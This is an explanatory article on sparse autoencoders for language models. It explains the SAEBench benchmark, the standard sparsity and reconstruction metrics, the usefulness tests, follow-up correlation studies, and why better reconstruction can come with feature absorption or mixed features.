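# SAEBench: do sparsity and reconstruction scores predict how useful a sparse autoencoder is?

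## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to judge them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, picked from a long learned list. Researchers hope that a person can make sense of each part. Since 2023 they have proposed many SAE designs and mostly ranked them by how few parts an SAE uses and how closely the sum matches the original activity. Neither score directly measures how useful an SAE is. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on these standard measures and on seven tests closer to actual use, which makes it possible to check whether SAEs that do well on the standard measures also do well on the other tests.

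### What an SAE does to an activation

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model then modifies. The vector at a given layer is the model's activation for that token. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open Google model that SAEBench mainly uses, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Later layers can use the fact that a passage is in French, or that it comes from a contract, only if these vectors encode it.

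Researchers used to study models one neuron at a time, looking at what makes each one fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the reasons they moved away from this: a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The usual explanation for the first problem is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it packs them into overlapping directions. If this is right, researchers should look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one concept. There may be far more features than neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes an early attempt to find them, which split a layer of 512 neurons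 into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

Recent work disputes this premise. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. If they are right, SAEs are less necessary than most people assumed, but that is a separate question from how to tell a good SAE from a bad one.

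The basic SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_E$ and adds a vector of offsets $b_E$; the function ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, $h$, has one entry for each of the SAE's latents, and the entry $h_j$ is the strength with which latent $j$ fires. There are many more latents than numbers in $x$ (up to about 65,000 in the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained), but most of them are at zero on any one token. The decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation, using a second matrix $W_D$ and a second vector of offsets $b_D$. Each latent owns one column of $W_D$, which can be written $w_j$, so the decoder does nothing more than add up directions:

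$$\hat{x} = b_D + \sum_j h_j\,w_j$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives an SAE with fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Training also keeps every column $w_j$ at a fixed length. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of all the columns. The loss doesn't refer to concepts, so if a latent fires on French text, it does so because a direction for French helped keep both the reconstruction error and the sum of strengths low.

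Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of active latents. But a latent at strength 0.01 adds as much to that count as one at strength 5, so the count gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. The basic design therefore penalises total strength instead, which also weakens latents that should be active. Several later designs are attempts to get sparsity without this side effect.

SAEBench compares seven designs. The ReLU SAE is the one just described. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold, below which it is set to zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. P-annealing gradually changes the penalty during training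 so that it more closely approximates a count of active latents. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains nested subsets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.

### Sparsity, reconstruction and the frontier between them

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Most work on SAEs uses values between 20 and 200, and SAEBench goes up to about 1,000. In an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token.

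For reconstruction there are two common measures. Mean squared error is the first term of the loss again, averaged over a sample of activations that the SAE did not train on. It treats an error in one direction as no better or worse than an equally large error in another, although the model may depend heavily on the one and hardly at all on the other. Loss recovered deals with this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and looking at how well the model still predicts text:

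$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

All three quantities are cross-entropy losses, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces it (zero-ablation). A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction did not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than zeros.

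Suppose the model's original loss is 2.5, zero-ablation raises it to 12.5, and the loss with the SAE in place is 2.7. Then loss recovered is $(2.7 - 12.5)/(2.5 - 12.5) = 0.98$. This score is close to a perfect 1 largely because the denominator is so large. Zeroing an entire layer's activations damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The same SAE still raises the model's loss by 8%, from 2.5 to 2.7.

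An L0 or reconstruction score means little without the other, because an SAE can always reconstruct better by using more latents. Researchers therefore train a design several times at different sparsities (Karvonen and colleagues aimed at L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640) and plot reconstruction against L0. The curve of the best reconstruction a design reaches at each L0 is its sparsity-fidelity frontier. By this standard, a new design counts as an improvement if its curve lies above the old ones.

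By 2024, L0 and loss recovered were the normal way to evaluate an SAE, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). The main reason is that nobody has a labelled list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against, and sparsity and reconstruction can be measured without one. These scores are also quick to compute and precise. In SAEBench's timings they took nine minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, with no setup, while the slowest of the other tests took 45 minutes plus another 45 for setup. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's other evaluations and found that none distinguished between SAEs as cleanly as mean squared error does.

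There is also a decent argument that the frontier should track quality. If activations are sums of a few features each, then an SAE that has found those features will reconstruct activations well with few latents. The converse doesn't follow, because an SAE might reach the same score with latents that match no feature. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good frontier as necessary but not sufficient. People use sparsity and reconstruction as proxy metrics because they can't measure the quality they care about.

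### The usefulness tests

SAEBench counts sparsity and reconstruction together as one of its eight measures. The other seven, which we can call usefulness tests, are each based on something a person might want from an SAE's latents, such as being able to interpret them or to change one concept without affecting others.

**Automated interpretability** measures whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. GPT-4o mini writes the description from passages that activated the latent, with the relevant tokens highlighted. A judge model then receives the description and 14 shuffled passages, ten random and four known to activate the latent, and predicts which ones will activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always predicted "none of them" would score about 0.71 (10 out of 14) if the latent didn't fire on the random passages,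 so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

**k-sparse probing** measures whether a small number of latents capture a pre-labelled concept, such as "this text is in French". A probe is a simple linear classifier that takes in a network's internal numbers. For each concept, the test runs labelled texts through the SAE, averages each latent's strength over each text, and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a probe on only those $k$ latents and records its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Its main results use $k = 1$, a strict test because the probe has to identify the concept from a single latent.

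**RAVEL** (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and learns a mask that selects the latents responsible for the country. It then copies the values of those latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model, which completes sentences about Paris. The cause score measures how reliably the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how reliably the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. SAEBench applies this test to cities (country, continent, language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field, gender),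 using only entities and sentence templates that the model already handles well. As a ceiling, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a method that can find its own directions in the activations instead of relying on an SAE's latents, and it scored 0.87.

**Unlearning** is an attempt to remove knowledge of a hazardous subject from the model and leave everything else alone. The test looks for latents that fire often on text about that subject and rarely on ordinary encyclopedia text, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subject and on unrelated ones such as geography and US history. Karvonen and colleagues try a range of settings for each SAE, throw out any that bring accuracy on the unrelated questions below 0.99, and record the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions among those that remain. (Both accuracies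 cover only questions that the unmodified model gets right however the options are ordered.)

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** measures whether an SAE can repair a biased classifier. It automates an earlier method, SHIFT, in which a person looks through the latents that influence a classifier and switches off those that have no business doing so. One of SAEBench's cases uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The test first trains a probe on a rigged sample in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so that the probe learns to rely on gender as well as profession. It then looks for the latents that represent gender, by training another probe to predict gender and giving each latent the attribution score

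$$(w_j \cdot p)\,(\bar{h}_j^{+} - \bar{h}_j^{-}),$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's direction, $p$ is the vector of the gender probe's weights, and $\bar{h}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{h}_j^{-}$ are the latent's mean strengths on texts about the one gender and the other. A latent gets a large score, positive or negative, if it points along the gender probe and also fires more for one gender. The test sets the highest-scoring latents to zero (20 of them in the paper's main results) and tries the biased probe again, this time on a balanced sample with male nurses and female professors in it. The score is

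$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

with $A_{\text{base}}$ the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced sample before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of an ideal probe, one trained directly on profession without the rigging. Suppose, for illustration, that the biased probe starts at 0.60 and reaches 0.74 after the ablation, and that the ideal probe gets 0.95. The SAE has closed 0.14 of a gap of 0.35, for a score of 0.40.

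Karvonen and colleagues introduced both SCR and the next test in a 2024 paper, where they also tried using a language model to filter out latents unrelated to the concept. SCR scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench leaves the filter out.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends the idea to data with no spurious correlation in it, which makes many more datasets usable. Take biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The test trains one probe per profession, each to tell its own profession from the rest. It finds the latents most relevant to, say, the dentist probe, sets them to zero, and measures how much accuracy each of the five probes loses. If the SAE keeps the professions in separate latents, the dentist probe should suffer and the others should not. Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$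 for its accuracy once the latents chosen for class $i$ are gone. Then

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

or in words, the accuracy drop on the target class minus the average drop on the others. If the target probes lose 0.20 on average and the others 0.05, the score is 0.15. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has its signs the other way round, which would give good SAEs negative scores. Chanin describes the score as a difference of drops, and that is clearly the intended meaning.)

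SCR and TPP set latents to zero, whereas the unlearning test pushes them to negative values and RAVEL overwrites them with values from elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because it removes a concept only if the test zeroes every latent that carries it. A large change to two or three latents, by contrast, may be enough to alter what a model does even if the concept is spread over fifty.

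In SCR and TPP, evaluators usually compute the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct and add it back after changing the latents, so that only the ablation affects the probes' inputs. Poor reconstruction therefore doesn't directly lower an SAE's scores on these two tests. It does in RAVEL, where Karvonen and colleagues left this step out because they found that it lowered the scores.

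The remaining test is for **feature absorption**, in which a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

Some of the seven tests are closer to practical tasks than others. Karvonen and colleagues describe most of them as relevant to existing problems, and name sparse probing and absorption as examples of diagnostics, which show something about how an SAE is built without performing a useful task. Unlearning and SCR are the most clearly practical, since people want to remove dangerous knowledge from models and bias from classifiers. RAVEL is close to a practical task if the goal is to edit a model's facts, and automated interpretability stands in for a person trying to read the latents. TPP is adapted from a debiasing task, but making a classifier stop recognising one profession, such as dentists, has no practical use, so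 TPP is probably better read as a diagnostic too.

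## What SAEBench found, and how strong the evidence is

SAEBench's main finding is that "gains on proxy metrics do not reliably translate to better practical performance" (Karvonen et al., abstract). The evidence is a series of cases in which one SAE beats another on sparsity and reconstruction but does worse on several usefulness tests. The word "reliably" matters because, in some of the same results, better sparsity and reconstruction scores do accompany better performance on the usefulness tests.

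### The SAEs they compared

Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs themselves, each on 500 million tokens of the same text in the same order, so that differences in scores would come from the designs. They trained each of the seven designs at three widths (4k, 16k and 65k latents) and aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640. They did this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model.

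That makes 252 combinations, with about one SAE for each. A gap between two individual SAEs could therefore be due to chance in training, so a gap that recurs at neighbouring L0 values is better evidence. This is why Karvonen and colleagues recommend training any new design at several sparsities. Doing so also helps because only the three TopK-style designs let a researcher set L0 exactly, and the other four can miss their targets.

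SAEBench also evaluates Gemma Scope, an existing collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, with widths from 16k to one million latents. Gemma Scope is useful for studying the effect of width but less so for comparing designs, because its SAEs were trained for longer than the others and on different data. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the 65k-latent SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, where the designs differ most clearly.

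### Where the rankings reverse

At L0 values below 100, the designs rank clearly on loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these gaps close, and only P-anneal and ReLU still score lower.

Matryoshka is fifth on that list, but in the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200 it has the best scores on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues also rank it first on sparse probing in the paper, but call it near best in the post that accompanied the March 2025 release. On SCR and absorption it leads by 30–40%. A researcher who went by the frontier would have chosen BatchTopK, which does worse than Matryoshka on four or five of the seven usefulness tests. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead.

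The other reversals between designs are smaller. P-anneal SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption, despite scoring lower on loss recovered. ReLU SAEs have the worst reconstruction but do about as well as the others on unlearning. They also score best on sparse probing with a single latent when L0 is above 200, though few people use SAEs with that many active latents.

As the number of latents grows from 4k to 65k, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for every design. But absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fall for most. Gemma Scope shows much the same pattern up to one million latents, with reconstruction and interpretability improving while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse.

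Most designs still had lower SCR scores at 65k latents than at 16k when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents the test zeroes from 5 to 500. They checked this because zeroing a fixed number could explain the fall in SCR, since 20 latents are a much smaller share of a 65k SAE than of a 4k one. ReLU SAEs were an exception and improved, though from the lowest scores of any design.

### How much the reversals show

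Karvonen and colleagues don't report a correlation coefficient between the standard scores and the usefulness tests. Their examples show that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier can be a misleading guide to usefulness, but we can't tell from them how often it is.

One way to put a number on this is Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of items and checks whether two rankings put that pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

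$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. (A version called $\tau_b$ adjusts the denominator for ties.)

Seven designs form 21 pairs. If a usefulness test put Matryoshka first and left the other six designs in their reconstruction order, Matryoshka would overtake four designs. That would reverse four pairs ($D = 4$) and leave 17 in the same order ($C = 17$), so $\tau = 13/21 \approx 0.62$. The most striking reversal in SAEBench is therefore compatible with fairly strong overall agreement between the reconstruction and usefulness rankings. On most tests the real $\tau$ is probably lower, because Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to tell TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal apart. If those five designs are nearly tied on usefulness, their order on the frontier predicts very little.

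Large gaps in reconstruction do seem to predict differences in usefulness. ReLU SAEs have the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beats them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. This fits the view of Karvonen and colleagues that a good sparsity-reconstruction frontier is necessary but not sufficient. The warning therefore applies mainly to choices among the newer designs, whose curves lie close together. It still matters because those are the choices researchers now face.

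Some of the tests also provide much weaker evidence than others. On sparse probing, all the SAEs beat a baseline that probes individual numbers in the raw activation, which scores 0.65, but the SAEs' scores fall in a narrow range, so small differences are hard to interpret. The unlearning test uses a single set of questions about hazardous biology, because Gemma-2-2B did so badly on the other available sets that there was little knowledge to remove. Chanin later found SCR and TPP unreliable. Without those two, the evidence for Matryoshka comes mostly from absorption and RAVEL. Absorption is a diagnostic rather than a practical task, so "practical performance" slightly overstates what the tests measured. The two most clearly practical tests are unlearning and SCR, and Matryoshka leads only on SCR.

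Matryoshka's lead on SCR does not carry over to Pythia-160M. The patterns on TPP, sparse probing and absorption also differ substantially there, although the reconstruction results are similar. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions and spelling only weakly, leaving little for the tests to measure. This is plausible, but it means the comparison between designs depends on one layer of one model.

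The benchmark's own history is another reason for caution, because a result on absorption reversed between releases. In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs despite their poor reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues wrote that by optimising the frontier the field had adopted designs that made absorption significantly worse. For the March 2025 release they trained new ReLU SAEs with an improved method, and these had the most absorption of any design. They attributed the earlier result to dead latents (latents that never fire), which had made up a high percentage of the old ReLU SAEs. That fits the results on width, since an SAE full of dead latents is in effect a narrower SAE, and narrower SAEs have less absorption. With the correction, ReLU comes last on both reconstruction and absorption, so this comparison now supports the frontier as a guide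 instead of counting against it.

### Does interpretability predict steering?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did calculate rank correlations across a large set of SAEs, but they tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. Steering means pushing a model's activations along a latent's direction to change what the model writes. Their analysis doesn't include reconstruction, so it can't confirm or refute what SAEBench found about proxy metrics.

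They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs (without Matryoshka and P-anneal) and six L0 values on each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. All had 16k latents. To steer with latent $j$, they replaced the activation $x$ with

$$x + \alpha\,m_j\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's direction, $m_j$ is a scale such as the latent's maximum strength, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. They did this for 100 latents from each SAE while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A judge model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the latent's concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A response that talks about cake but has stopped making sense therefore earns nothing. They chose $\alpha$ using half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other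 half.

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's $\tau_b$ between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, when a coin flip would give 50%. Some of this agreement may come from differences in sparsity, so Wang and colleagues also compared SAEs with about the same L0:

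| Approximate L0 | $\tau_b$, all sampled latents | $\tau_b$, strongly steering latents only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the individual figures are rough. The interval for the 0.54 runs from 0.16 to 0.87, and neither negative value in the middle column is distinguishable from zero. Still, the link appears to be real in very sparse SAEs and to fade as more latents become active. The six values in the middle column average 0.17, well below the overall figure.

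The right-hand column comes from a second experiment. Most latents barely steer at all: the average score before any selection was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for latents that have a large effect on the model's output. They amplified one latent at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and kept the latents with the biggest changes in either direction. This roughly doubled the steering scores, to between 0.29 and 0.40. The overall correlation with interpretability then fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. (In the first version of the paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection instead, and got −0.07.)

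This drop means only that an SAE's average interpretability won't help researchers find the SAE with the best steering latents. It doesn't show whether those latents are themselves interpretable, because the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE, while the new steering score describes only a selected group of its latents. An SAE could have many uninterpretable latents and a few that are both easy to understand and excellent for steering.

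### Correlating reconstruction with the tests

Zhang and Wang (2026) report the missing correlations for reconstruction in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They ranked 246 of the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained by loss recovered, within each combination of model and width. They then compared these ranks with scores on the usefulness tests using Spearman's coefficient, which measures how well two rankings agree and also runs from −1 to 1.

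Their results seem to contradict SAEBench. Loss recovered had a correlation of 0.97 with RAVEL and 0.77 with TPP, but −0.56 with unlearning and −0.66 with automated interpretability. So SAEs that reconstructed better tended to be worse for removing knowledge and harder to interpret.

Zhang and Wang explain the high values by saying that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can edit it. This makes good sense for RAVEL, where reconstruction errors directly affect the score. It is less convincing for TPP, where reconstruction errors matter only indirectly. For example, if the SAE missed the part of the activation that contains information about dentists, zeroing latents won't remove that information.

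Differences in L0 may explain much of the pattern, because L0 affects both sides of the comparison and Zhang and Wang describe no control for it. Karvonen and colleagues had observed that SAEs with more active latents (a higher L0) reconstruct better and score higher on RAVEL and TPP, while sparser SAEs are often easier to interpret. The correlations with RAVEL, TPP and interpretability have the signs this would produce. For example, if a single design is trained at six L0 values, and loss recovered and RAVEL both rise at every step, their rank correlation is exactly 1, but that doesn't help someone choose between two designs at an L0 of 80.

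The SAEBench finding is about that kind of choice. A better frontier means better reconstruction at the same L0, so the relevant correlation is the one across designs with L0 held fixed, which neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Zhang and Wang report. The 0.97 does show that anyone who compares RAVEL scores without matching L0 may mostly be measuring L0.

A few smaller studies compared reconstruction with other kinds of usefulness, and most found little connection. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 13 Gemma Scope SAEs from one layer to steer a model away from complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently tracked how well an SAE balanced safety against the model's general usefulness. The researchers still expect extremely poor reconstruction to hurt, but none of their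 SAEs reconstructed that poorly.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect on the model's behaviour, using six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B. Across three behaviours, reconstruction error was barely correlated with two measures of prediction error, with all correlations between −0.11 and 0.03. If reconstruction mattered for this, SAEs with larger reconstruction errors should have given worse predictions. But with only six SAEs, reconstruction error may not have varied much.

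Results for image models are mixed. In *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a medical vision model, SAEs with better reconstruction tended to have latents that corresponded more closely to particular diagnostic classes. Latents also became more specific as sparsity increased, but less specific again once the SAEs were too sparse. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, most pairs of reconstruction and interpretability measures were at most moderately correlated.

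*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) comes closest to a direct experiment. It took a ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M with an L0 of about 160, fine-tuned it into a new design that reconstructs better, and trained probes on the latents for eight SAEBench tasks. Average accuracy was 93.69% before the change and 93.71% after, so the better reconstruction brought no measurable gain. The paper used this comparison only to check that the fine-tuning had done no harm. It is a weak test of anything more, because the probes could use all 16,384 latents at once and so could do well even if no single latent matched a concept.

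## Why better reconstruction can come with worse latents

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would only need a separate latent for each distinct activation, pointing in that activation's direction. SAEs are trained to break activations into parts, but this one would be a lookup table whose active latent only identified the whole activation.

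Real SAEs have much milder versions of this problem. Training can improve an SAE's tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction by absorbing a general concept into more specific latents, or by blending concepts that tend to occur together.

### Feature absorption

Suppose 10% of tokens are about pigs and 30% are about other mammals. Suppose the model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1. A clean SAE has a mammal latent that fires on 40% of tokens and a pig latent that fires on 10%, so together they contribute 0.5 to the average L0.

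If the pig latent instead points along both directions at once, it can reconstruct a pig token by itself, so the mammal latent can stay off. The mammal latent then fires on 30% of tokens and the pig latent on 10%, and L0 falls to 0.4 with exactly the same reconstruction. This second SAE is better on a frontier plot, but its mammal latent now fires only on mammals other than pigs and misses a quarter of all mammal tokens. Someone who looked only at the passages where it fires wouldn't notice the problem, because those passages are all about mammals.

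The penalty in the basic SAE's loss is also lower for the second SAE. Every latent's direction has length 1, so on a pig token the combined latent has a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the two clean latents have a strength of 1 each, or 2 in total.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the SAE's loss when one feature only ever fires alongside another. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S stays off on the token "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent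 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component.

SAEBench measures absorption with the same spelling task. For each letter, it trains a linear probe on the model's activations and treats the probe's direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) as the true feature. It then finds the letter's main latents, which are the single latent that best predicts the letter and any further latent that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier catches; 1 is perfect.) It includes the further latents because a concept can split into latents that together cover every case, such as one for capital L and one for lower-case l.

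The test then looks at each token whose first letter the probe gets right. Let $C_{\text{main}}$ be the sum of $h_j\,(w_j \cdot p)$ over the main latents, which is how much of the letter's direction they supply, and let $C_{\text{abs}}$ be the same sum over the absorbing latents. If the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the token's score is

$$\frac{C_{\text{abs}}}{C_{\text{abs}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

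and otherwise it is 0. If the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short", the score for that token is 1. If it fires weakly and supplies one unit while other latents supply three, the score is 0.75. SAEBench averages over tokens and reports 1 minus the result, so that higher is better.

The original metric also required that switching off the absorbing latent affect the model's spelling. This test only works in early and middle layers, because by the later layers the model has already copied the letter to another token. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the requirement and also counted partial absorption. Their version works at any layer but is less specific. With their published settings, any other latent that supplies any positive amount of the letter's direction counts as absorbing, so a bad score may partly reflect many slight overlaps.

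### Mixing correlated features

Absorption lowers L0 and leaves reconstruction unchanged. When L0 is too low, wrong latents can also reconstruct better than the right ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed this with a toy model that generates artificial activations from features the researchers chose. The model had 50 orthogonal features with correlated firing. On average, 11 were active at once, so the model's true L0 was 11.

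An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the true features exactly, but in one trained at an L0 of 5, every latent blended several features. The researchers then built an SAE directly from the true features, restricted it to an L0 of 5, and ran it and the trained L0-5 SAE on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Trained SAEs also had lower error at other L0 values below 11, so a researcher who relied on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity would have rejected the correct SAE.

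A smaller case from the same paper shows why. Suppose an SAE may fire only one latent per input. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and the remaining inputs are empty. A latent that points purely along feature 1 has no error on the first group, but on the second it misses feature 2 entirely, for a squared error of 1. Its average error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the two features in the ratio 60 to 40 has errors of 0.308 and 0.077 on the two groups, and an average of only 0.154. (Another arrangement does even better here. Feature 2 never occurs alone, so the SAE could keep a pure latent for feature 1 and point its other latent equally along both features. That brings the error to zero, and it is absorption again.)

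Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that an SAE with too few active latents can lower its error by mixing features. Theorem F.1 covers two features and one active latent. If the features ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. Theorem F.2 covers any number of features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can have active latents, the SAE with the correct latents is not even a local minimum of the error, because an arbitrarily small tilt of one latent towards a feature that the SAE has to leave out can lower the error. A tilt of size $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on inputs with the missing feature in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and adds error elsewhere only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Training should therefore move away from the correct latents even if it starts there. This happened in a five-feature toy model with a true L0 of 2, when the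 researchers started an SAE at the true features and trained it at an L0 of 1.8.

The theorems assume a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoder and decoder and has no offset vectors. In this setting, training always favours adding some of the missing feature. The trained SAEs instead added positively correlated features, subtracted negatively correlated ones, and left uncorrelated ones alone. The offsets probably explain this difference, because they can supply the average contribution of whatever the SAE leaves out, so mixing only helps with the correlated part. Negative mixing could be common in language, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component for Harry Potter.

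Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features also merges correlated features, and that narrower SAEs do this more. Absorption tends to get worse as SAEs get wider, so changing the width to reduce one problem tends to worsen the other.

### How Matryoshka training counters absorption

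A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested groups at once. If $M$ is the set of group sizes, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| x - \Big(b_D + \sum_{j \le m} h_j\,w_j\Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

plus a small term that revives dead latents. For Gemma-2-2B they used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on.

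In the pig example, suppose the mammal latent is in the first group and the pig latent only joins in the second. The first group can't reconstruct the pig direction, which adds a squared error of 1 on 10% of tokens, or 0.1 on average. If the mammal latent also stays off on pigs, the first group misses both directions, and its average error doubles to 0.2. The training loss therefore penalizes the hole in the mammal latent, which it doesn't do in an ordinary SAE. This penalty depends on the two latents being in different groups. If they enter together, every reconstruction that can use the mammal latent can also use the pig latent.

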